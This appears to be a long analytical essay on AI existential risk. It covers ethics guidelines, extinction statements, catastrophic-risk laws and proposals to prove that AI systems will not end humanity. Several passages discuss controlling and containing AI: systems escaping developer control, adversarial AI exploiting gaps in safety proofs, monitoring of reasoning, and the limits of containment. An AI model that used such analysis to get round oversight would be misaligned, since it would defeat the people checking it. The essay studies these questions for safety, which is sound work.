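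Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments and other organisations. Sixty mentioned avoiding harm (non-maleficence) and 41 mentioned doing good (beneficence). The guidelines rarely defined beneficence. Among the few that gave more detail, some referred to well-being and flourishing, and others to economic prosperity or augmenting human senses.

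The guidelines also disagreed about who should benefit, variously naming customers, society, humanity, "as many people as possible", all sentient creatures and the planet. These aims differ, since a system could benefit a company's customers while harming other people.

The counts fit Critch and Krueger's claim, but they are weak evidence for it. Jobin and colleagues counted words such as "security", "protection" and "prevention" under non-maleficence, which helps explain why it came up more often than beneficence. Documents that mention harm also do not necessarily agree about it. Harm in the guidelines mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy and bodily injury, and the guidelines differed over whether developers should always avoid harm or weigh it against benefits. Beneficence is not unusual in lacking a definition, since the sixty guidelines that mentioned responsibility rarely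 defined it either.

*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), a later review of 200 documents by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, can't settle the comparison because it puts beneficence and non-maleficence into a single category. Extinction is also much narrower than harm, so a better test is whether people with different values will sign a statement about extinction.

### Who signs, and what they sign

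The best-known such statement, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, is a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center says that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the short text was meant to help. The statement is an almost pure example of an incompletely theorized agreement because it gives no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy.

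The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, did not sign and has dismissed such fears as exaggerated. He mainly disputed that AI poses such a risk, and did not claim that extinction would be acceptable.

Two statements from 2025 asked for more. The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, but left governments to negotiate the list. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The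 heads of the three companies had been willing to name the danger, but they did not sign this call for a ban that would have stopped their work.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is about keeping humans in charge of AI, a broader aim than preventing extinction. Its endorsers include the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America. These organisations would probably give very different accounts of a good life, but their agreement suggests that people can also unite around human control, at least while nobody has to specify how much control is enough.

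Forty-two fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's science academy, signed a letter in September 2026 asking it to tell government and the media that the pace of AI development was an emergency. Almost 200 researchers had signed by the time Times Higher Education published *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’*. The mathematicians behind the letter had seen AI systems reach the level of top researchers in many parts of their subject, which persuaded them not to dismiss warnings about extinction as hype.

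Governments' behavior seems to fit the asymmetry. In November 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and others signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a declaration in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about sixty other countries, including China, signed. But the American government had changed in between, and British officials complained that the Paris text was too vague about governance and did too little on national security, so we can't tell how much the declarations' different subjects mattered.

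All of these texts also have a selection problem. Organisers word a statement so that the people they want will sign it, and those who disagree usually don't sign. A long list of names shows that very different people can agree, but not what share of people agree.

### Numbers for catastrophe

Laws provide a harder test than statements, because companies and courts have to apply the words. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

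- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property

The model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escape the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

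New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same two thresholds and nearly the same wording.

The thresholds were negotiable. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law set the threshold at 100 or more deaths or serious injuries. A California State Assembly committee analysed a draft definition of catastrophic risk with a threshold of more than 100. No theory of value explains why 51 deaths would be a catastrophe and 50 would not. But someone who preferred 100 can still apply a threshold of 50, and extinction is far above either.

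Legislators could settle on a number because the definition only has to identify some events that are clearly bad. It can leave out other bad events and still be useful. A definition of benefit for use in a proof is harder to write, because one omitted loss could outweigh all the gains it counts. Suppose a legislature defined a beneficial AI system as one that raises average income. A system could meet that definition while making people lonely, ill or powerless, and few people would accept that it had benefited them.

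The laws also require fairly little of companies. According to Cooley, both focus on transparency and reporting and do not set detailed limits on deployment. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes. Legislators might have argued much longer over the same definition if meeting it had triggered a ban.

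Both laws also leave open how likely the harm must be. A developer cannot tell from "foreseeable and material" whether a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone counts. Because the harm has to come from a single incident, the definition does not fit a slow loss of human influence in which nobody dies until it is too late to recover.

### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Its 2018 charter, one of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed, defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it gives no comparable definition of benefit.

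The question became practical in 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business and the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. They had to protect the charitable mission, but they did not need a theory of human benefit to do so. They obtained commitments about control and safety, each of which a regulator can check. The nonprofit would keep control of the company, the directors would consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and a safety committee could stop a release.

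Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its original purpose. The dispute centred on what the other founders had promised him and whether they had misused charitable donations. A court can answer those questions from emails, contracts and charity law, again without deciding what would benefit humanity.

OpenAI's mission has therefore worked in law much as Sunstein's abstract principles do. People could share it, and even litigate over it, by turning to narrower questions for which there was evidence. This makes the mission usable for governance, but it doesn't provide a formula from which to prove a theorem.

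### How bad people think extinction is

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested ordinary people's views in experiments with about 2,500 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone.

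Most participants thought extinction was the worst outcome and that people should prevent it. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and extinction. Parfit believed the second difference was by far the greater, because extinction also prevents all future generations. Only about a quarter of participants agreed without further prompting.

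More of them agreed when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the question was about an animal species. About three quarters agreed when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and think about the long-term loss only when something draws their attention to it.

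The experiments suggest that people agree on avoiding extinction, but mostly because of the harm of killing. People who think this way might care much less about a system that left everyone alive but made extinction unavoidable in 200 years. They might also not give preventing extinction special priority over preventing disasters that leave survivors. The participants came from only two countries, so the experiments can't establish what people elsewhere think.

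In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought either that nobody should develop AI that surpasses people until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, so an independent survey would be better evidence. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept the technology after a convincing proof.

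### When people disagree about what counts

Even the narrow meaning of extinction depends on what a human being is. Critch and Krueger cite Hans Moravec, who imagined people replacing themselves with digital emulations of their minds, and Robin Hanson, who described an economy in which such emulations do most of the work. They set the question aside because they suspect the answer makes little difference to most present approaches to existential safety. That is reasonable for research on keeping machines under control, but it would not be for a system that offered to copy people into computers.

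Suppose a machine scans everyone's brain, destroys the original and runs the copy in a pleasant simulation. Ines believes the copy would be her, and values the change at +50. Kofi believes he would die and a stranger would have his memories, and values it at −100. They agree that extinction is terrible, but this doesn't help them decide whether to use the machine. Their dispute is as hard to settle as any dispute about benefit, and if Kofi is right, using the machine would kill everyone.

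The wider term, existential catastrophe, raises more problems. In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several ways to define it. A definition can judge an event by how the future turns out or by humanity's prospects at the time. If it uses prospects, it must also specify whether the event has to reduce humanity's potential, meaning how good a future is still possible, or the expected value of its future.

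Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 1,000 units and otherwise gets nothing, and then some event reduces that chance to 1%. Humanity's potential is still 1,000, because the good future remains possible, but the expected value has fallen from 500 to 10. The event is a catastrophe if the definition is based on expected value, but not if it is based on potential. Using expected value also requires someone to supply the probabilities and to say how good each future would be.

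Critch and Krueger avoid most disputes about what counts as benefit by considering only extinction. Preventing extinction is easier to agree on because it leaves out much of what people care about. Under their narrow definition, even permanent human misery would count as a success. If they widened the definition to exclude misery, they would have to say how bad a life must be to count as misery, which is the kind of question they hoped to avoid.

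### Which dangers belong on the list

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the idea that extinction would be one recognisable event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

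If she is right, people who agree to prevent extinction have not yet agreed on what to prevent. One may think mass surveillance is a separate political issue, and another may think it is an early stage of the same disaster. They still share a goal, but to settle this they need evidence about how societies fail, and they will probably disagree about the value of privacy and economic security while they look for it.

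In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that research on existential risk has relied heavily on contested ideas, including the view that humanity should fulfil a vast technological potential. On that view, a stable society that chose to stop developing technology could count as an existential catastrophe, even if its members considered it a success. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction separately from such ideals and to give the public more say in decisions about risk.

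Their criticism applies mainly to the wide definition, and in one respect it supports Critch and Krueger, who do not count technological stagnation as extinction. It still matters for any practical guarantee, because someone must decide which people count as human, how long humanity has to survive and how much risk is acceptable. Agreement that extinction is bad doesn't give a small group of researchers the authority to make those decisions for everyone.

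Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that focusing on extinction can exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons and lead people who doubt the predictions to resist safety measures. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found much work on practical problems such as noisy data, adversarial attacks and poor monitoring.

The review shows that researchers can work on AI safety without sharing a concern about extinction. It offers less evidence about resistance, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh present as a potential drawback but did not measure. Their search also ended in November 2023 and left out forums such as LessWrong, where people often discuss existential risk. Still, they identify a gap in the argument from agreement, since a person can agree that extinction would be terrible but see no reason to organise AI research around it.

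### Probabilities and acceptable costs

People who accept the goal often disagree about how likely extinction is. In a 2016 survey that Critch and Krueger quote, AI researchers estimated the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability was 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% for an extremely good one.

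Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recently put the risk of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. Hinton had earlier estimated a 10% to 20% chance within thirty years, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax.

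Such differences can decide what a person supports. Suppose policy D will happen with probability p, and slowing AI development would halve that probability but cost everyone 2 units. Slowing down is worth the cost in expectation if

100 · p/2 > 2,

that is, if p is above 4%. Someone who puts p at 10% should support it, and someone who puts it at 1% should oppose it, though both consider D the worst outcome. If slowing down costs 8 units instead, perhaps because it delays new medicines, p has to be above 16%, and the first person should oppose it too.

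In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies backed him, according to The New Indian Express's *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. This did not mean they agreed on what any one company should do alone. Two months later, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement that called Anthropic reckless. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), they complained that the company warns about self-improving AI systems yet races to build them first.

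Both sides in this dispute say they fear losing control of such systems. A company can share its critics' fear and still continue if it believes that its rivals are more dangerous. Suppose it estimates a 10% risk of extinction if it stays in the lead and 20% if it stops and a less careful rival takes over. If its decision to stop persuaded everyone to slow down, the risk would fall to 5%. With q as the chance that the others follow, stopping reduces the risk only if

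5q + 20(1 − q) < 10,

so q has to be above two thirds. A critic who thinks that others would probably follow, or that the company is no more careful than its rivals, will reach the opposite conclusion.

The evidence on q is indirect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that his company pursues self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. This suggests that a company that distrusts its rivals will be reluctant to stop first. Trump has argued that casting doubt on AI development could benefit China. The Center for AI Safety, however, expects that a slowdown by American companies would probably slow Chinese developers too, because they often copy American models' abilities instead of advancing the frontier themselves.

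## Proving that a system will not end humanity

People who agree that extinction would be terrible can still disagree about whether a particular AI system would cause it. A proof could settle part of that disagreement, because even people who distrust the company that built the system can check the proof. If extinction is easier to define than benefit, a theorem about extinction should at least be easier to state.

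### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including Russell and Bengio, set out a plan for proofs of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that developers of potentially dangerous AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already do, and that tests alone cannot show this. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day. They cite bridges as an example of what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

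Testing helps even less with extinction. A car maker can estimate a failure rate by counting failures over a million miles of driving, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way, because it can happen only once.

The plan has three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. One of its examples is an AI system that screens synthetic DNA orders so that laboratories don't manufacture a dangerous pathogen. The world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The specification requires the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier has to prove that the system does this, or put a limit on the chance that it fails.

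For each state of the world and each action, the world model gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. It gives a set because people cannot always put a single number on their uncertainty. Suppose biologists know only that an altered virus has between a 1% and a 5% chance of spreading from person to person. The model keeps the whole range, and a guarantee has to hold even at 5%.

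The model can treat human behaviour in the same way, by listing everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The verifier then checks the system against each possibility. This avoids the need for an accurate theory of human psychology, but makes proofs harder to get. For example, no screening software can pass if the list includes a technician who unplugs the screening system.

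Engineers can write such models by hand for aircraft controllers. For anything as complicated as an economy, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI would have to help, for instance by writing models as programs for human experts to audit. The most ambitious option is to derive the model from the laws of physics.

The **safety specification** is a function that assigns each pair of a policy and a world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that no approved sequence causes an epidemic. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. A level 7 specification would amount to a complete definition of benefit, which is far more than the DNA example needs.

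They also require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising afterwards. Safety fits this requirement better than benefit, because a system that keeps a risk below an agreed limit has finished that part of its job, but it could nearly always make somebody's life a little better.

But a specification against harm in general would bring back many of the problems of defining benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default level of utility, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. To use this definition, somebody has to settle what people prefer and choose the default level. A specification against extinction does not need utilities, but it still has to define what a human being is and what it means to cause something.

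Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. The lower levels are kinds of testing. At level 9 the verifier establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read. People can trust a proof that is too long to read if they trust the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

The resulting certificate states that if the world model m is right, the chance that policy π violates the specification is at most some number δ. Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for errors in m. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification for n steps in the model does so in reality with a probability of at least

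(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With one step a day, this comes to only 69% for a year if ε is one in a thousand, and about 96% for a century if ε is one in a million. Even a flawless proof therefore guarantees little about the long run unless the model is extremely reliable.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that operators could watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simpler backup system if they see any. They also suggest letting an AI system run for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again, which shortens the period that each proof has to cover.

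### A short list of constraints

David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, thinks that existential safety needs nothing close to a level 7 specification. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, where "deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his wording, which concerns features of finite stretches of the future in a world model. Each feature takes a value of zero or less, and zero means that nothing violates the constraint. According to the hypothesis, there is a list of such features that people can understand and that meets two conditions:

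- If every feature stays close to zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Keeping every feature close to zero is feasible.

If this is true, avoiding catastrophe and getting everything people want are separate problems, as *Safety First* puts it, and researchers can solve the first without solving the second. The hypothesis is similar to Critch and Krueger's claim that existential safety is a less general problem than benefit, but it is more precise.

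Dalrymple's candidates for the list are constraints on crossing boundaries, which he would define with Markov blankets, a concept from statistics. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates a thing from its surroundings, so that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Skin is a rough example. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes Dalrymple as saying that such constraints could stop people from dying of violence or pandemics, which cross the boundary from outside, but probably not of cancer, which develops inside it. He accepts this gap because the aim is only to make existential safety highly probable. In a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality*, he called the approach his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

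A counterexample to a list of constraints would be a future in which none of them is violated and humanity still dies out. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might end this way, for example if AI firms bought farmland at the market price until people couldn't afford food. Nobody would have attacked anyone or crossed a boundary without permission.

But a scenario like this refutes only one list. The hypothesis is that some list works, so its defenders could add a constraint that protects people's access to food and land. Refuting the hypothesis would require showing that every list people can understand still allows some catastrophe. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* expresses this suspicion about any finite set of rules, but nobody has proved it.

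The hypothesis would also fail if every sufficient list were impossible to satisfy. For example, stopping a pandemic might require confining infected people who refuse to stay at home, which violates their boundaries to protect everyone else's. The hypothesis allows small violations, since the features only need to stay close to zero. But someone would then have to decide how much confinement a given reduction in risk justifies, and the hypothesis was supposed to avoid such trade-offs between values.

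### Whether proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had made a stronger claim the year before in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable AGI (artificial general intelligence). They want dangerous equipment to operate only when given a proof of safety. In their main example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design program, the chips that run it, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the plan would have to get past all of them.

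This scheme does not require anyone to trust the AI that writes the proofs. Even if the AI were far more intelligent than people and hostile to them, a false proof would still fail the check. One proof checker that Tegmark and Omohundro mention is 300 lines of code.

Their argument that nothing else will do starts from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms.
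2. So if a safety property has no proof, it is false in at least one model.
3. Since computers have a finite number of states, there must be some way to violate the property.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find it, and a malicious one will exploit it.

In this theorem, a "model" is any situation that fits the axioms, whether or not it is the real one. Suppose the axioms state that a door opens only with a key, but not who has the key. It is then impossible to prove that a burglar will stay out, because he has the key in some models, even if the real key is lost. A proof of safety may therefore be missing because the description is incomplete, even if the system is safe.

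The argument is sounder for an isolated computer with a complete description, but even then a proof might exist that nobody can find. A memory of 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so checking them one at a time is impossible in practice. Shorter proofs often exist, but Gödel's theorem does not guarantee one.

Tegmark and Omohundro also have a better, more practical argument. A capable adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate what people believe, but it cannot make a false theorem pass a correct checker. This is a good reason to use proofs wherever possible, but proof is not sufficient, because the adversary can attack the premises instead, for example by bribing the technician. In their later paper with Dalrymple, Tegmark and Omohundro are more cautious and recommend a portfolio of methods that includes testing.

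### No validated model of the world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that we have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, he argues, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the present state of the world to derive strong guarantees.

In the LessWrong discussion of Dickson's post, Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models based on it. Other participants were not convinced that this helps. One argued that someone who knew only the fundamental theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Another argued that proving a program will do no damage elsewhere on the internet would require a model of every other program it might affect, including undiscovered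 bugs, and that the equivalent proof for a piece of DNA would be much harder.

*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar point about biology. The speaker says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and that the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies are fair, but a valid guarantee that the risk of extinction is at most 40% would not be much use.

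Their last reply is that an AI system can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one pathogen, while a proof of safety has to cover all of them. The Human Fragility Argument also describes systems that kill people through side effects, without planning to.

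Narrower theorems avoid much of the problem. Nobody can currently prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless, but engineers might well prove that a machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. Omohundro's aims in the LessWrong discussion are closer to this. He wants to protect computers, cryptography and other infrastructure against attack, and does not claim to prove that an AI's behaviour is good. A theorem about the DNA machine would remove some routes to extinction, but it would not cover a new pathogen, which a very capable AI system might design.

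### Programs that nobody can check

Other researchers object on logical grounds. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016 preprint; journal version 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will harm people.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. Take any program T with an input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes on a given input, which Turing showed is impossible.

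The usual reply, which Omohundro gives in the LessWrong discussion, is that designers can build systems to be easy to verify. A checker can also refuse anything it cannot prove safe, so that it blocks some harmless programs but never approves a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a checker by definition, because they require a containment strategy to let every harmless program run.

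They also argue that restricted programs are not enough, because a superintelligent machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input. But even if the machine is too general to verify, people can require a proof for each action it proposes. For example, it might propose a DNA sequence of ten thousand letters, which is not an arbitrary program. Whether the sequence is dangerous depends on biology, so the difficulty is again the lack of a good world model, not undecidability.

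The paper's example of busy beavers shows that the theorem still allows proofs about particular cases. A busy beaver is a simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about forty of the programs with five internal states had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online group settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

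Newer impossibility results depend just as much on their definitions. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that safety, trust and AGI are incompatible, but they define safety as never making a false claim and AGI as always matching or exceeding human ability. A system could fail their safety test by getting one theorem wrong, without putting anybody in danger. Young writes in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. That makes a fast method for all cases unlikely, but it doesn't rule out proofs for systems designed to be simple.

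Finding proofs may be the part of the plan that has progressed fastest. Tegmark and Omohundro reported in 2023 that an AI system had proved 82.6% of the theorems in a standard collection, and AI has become much better at mathematics since then. But better theorem provers don't determine which theorem to prove or whether its premises are true.

### Many systems, each safe alone

A proof about one system can also leave out what many systems do together. Small risks add up across systems as they do across repeated operations.

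A safety proof for one system can miss harms that many systems cause together. Suppose people can survive up to 100 units of a gas a year, and 150 automated factories each provably release no more than one unit a year. Each factory is safe on its own, but together they can release 150 units.

In principle, guaranteed safe AI covers this case. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every relevant effect of the system and its environment, so a correct model of one factory would include the other 149. They also describe how to divide a large proof into contracts between components, in which each component meets its obligations as long as the others meet theirs. But the owner of one factory may have no access to competitors' machines and no control over how many more they build.

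Tegmark and Omohundro propose networks of contracts that hardware would enforce, so that each participant bears the consequences of the harm it does to others. A contract could limit each factory to two thirds of a unit, for a total of 100. This works only if every factory is in the network. Somebody also has to decide how to divide the 100 units, which raises a dispute about who benefits. A poor country with two factories might reasonably ask for more units than a rich country with fifty factories is willing to give it.

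It is even less clear what contracts would limit if the harm is a gradual loss of human influence. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that competition could cause this loss even if developers solved alignment completely. A company changes very little when it takes a person out of a decision, and there is no agreed unit of influence in which a contract could state a limit.

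### Safety cases and the state of practice

Nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI system will not end humanity, so much of the current discussion is about safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. It presents a safety case as one way to do this.

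A safety case has to justify the premises that a proof assumes. For the DNA machine, engineers might prove that the software never approves a sequence on the list. The safety case would include that proof, along with evidence that the list is up to date, that nobody can tamper with the hardware and that staff can't bypass the check. It could also rest on non-mathematical evidence, such as tests showing that a model lacks the skills to help with an attack.

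Dalrymple and colleagues ask for safety cases with quantitative guarantees and accept both experimental and theoretical arguments, so the two approaches are compatible. But a developer can write a persuasive safety case from weak evidence, and no simple program can check it.

In 2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop Dalrymple's approach. Companies have moved more towards safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI made a proposal on safety cases for training. Training matters because a system can do damage before its release, for instance if it has internet access while it learns.

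Existing practice falls well short of either standard, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six categories, using evidence from before 3 June 2026. Existential safety was the weakest category. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed.

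Krueger and Russell were on the panel, and Krueger called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The reviewers gave some credit for research on how models work internally, for monitoring models' written reasoning and for provisions against loss of control. But they objected that "detection is not prevention". Detecting a dangerous plan helps only if somebody can then stop it.

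These grades are the reviewers' judgements, not measurements of risk, and the reviewers chose their own weights. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the failing companies did not answer the institute's survey. A company might do more than it discloses, but a guarantee that outsiders cannot examine would not reassure them.

### What would carry over to other benefits

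Critch and Krueger's second claim was that research on preventing extinction might yield techniques for securing other global benefits. So far, much of the transfer in formal verification has gone the other way, with AI safety researchers borrowing methods that engineers developed for computer chips, aircraft controllers and train scheduling. This is still mildly encouraging for the claim, since it shows that the same mathematics works for very different goals.

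World models are the most promising candidates. A model that predicts how diseases spread can help a government prevent extinction and also decide where to send vaccines. Dalrymple and colleagues list medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate among the possible uses of their approach. A good model is useful for nearly any goal, including planning an attack, because it predicts what will happen regardless of what people want.

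Oversight by many parties could also carry over. Under guaranteed safe AI, governments and the public could inspect a system's specification and challenge the assumptions in its world model. Rival countries could check the certificate without trusting each other or the developer. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which were ratified largely because each country could verify what the others were doing. Tegmark and Omohundro add that zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could protect secrets during such checks.

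Countries could use the same tools to enforce a treaty on carbon emissions or overfishing, where each also fears that the others will cheat. But they would first have to agree on how to divide the emissions or the fish, because verification only helps them keep an agreement. The same is true of most other benefits. It is less of a problem for preventing extinction, since almost everyone wants the same outcome.

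Specifications would be the part of a safety proof that carries over least to a proof of benefit. For example, a rule that no machine may produce a known pathogen does not cover who should get a new medicine first.

Powerful enforcement can serve bad ends too. Chips that run only approved programs could block a dangerous AI system, but they could also block a newspaper that criticises the government. In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro says that his intended final state requires all AI systems to operate under a single proven infrastructure. If nobody could change its rules, people would have to get them right the first time. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan allows contracts about how to change other contracts, for example by a vote, but deciding who votes and by what rule would again be a question of social choice.

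Critch and Krueger's claim is therefore plausible for methods of prediction, checking and enforcement. It is much weaker for deciding what counts as a benefit and how to share it, the two questions that made benefit hard to prove in the first place.

### What proven survival leaves open

Google DeepMind has remarked that never building AGI would also be safe. Completely isolating a superintelligent machine, an extreme precaution that Alfonseca and colleagues mention, would be safe too, but it would give up whatever good the machine could do. In both cases, safety is easy to prove because no benefit has to be preserved.

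A system that does nothing may not meet a specification that requires people to survive every threat, including asteroids and engineered diseases. A system that did meet it would provide a real benefit, but it could still leave most people poor or keep them under a government they hate.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from 2025, that people who care about the long term should pay more attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then be 10% as good as the best possible one, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large.

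However, the 10% is hard to defend because it requires a scale for comparing whole futures, and people who disagree about what makes a single life go well will not agree on that scale. MacAskill thinks that even a future most people would consider wonderful might fall far short of the best, for example if its inhabitants were making a serious moral mistake without knowing it. Someone who thinks such a future would be nearly perfect will put more weight on survival than he does.

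The calculation also leaves out how difficult each improvement is and the order in which people can make them. Survivors may be able to correct a bad future later, whereas extinction is permanent, which favours working on survival first, provided that survivors remain free to change course. A system could have a valid certificate that it guarantees survival and still take away that freedom by locking society permanently into its present form.
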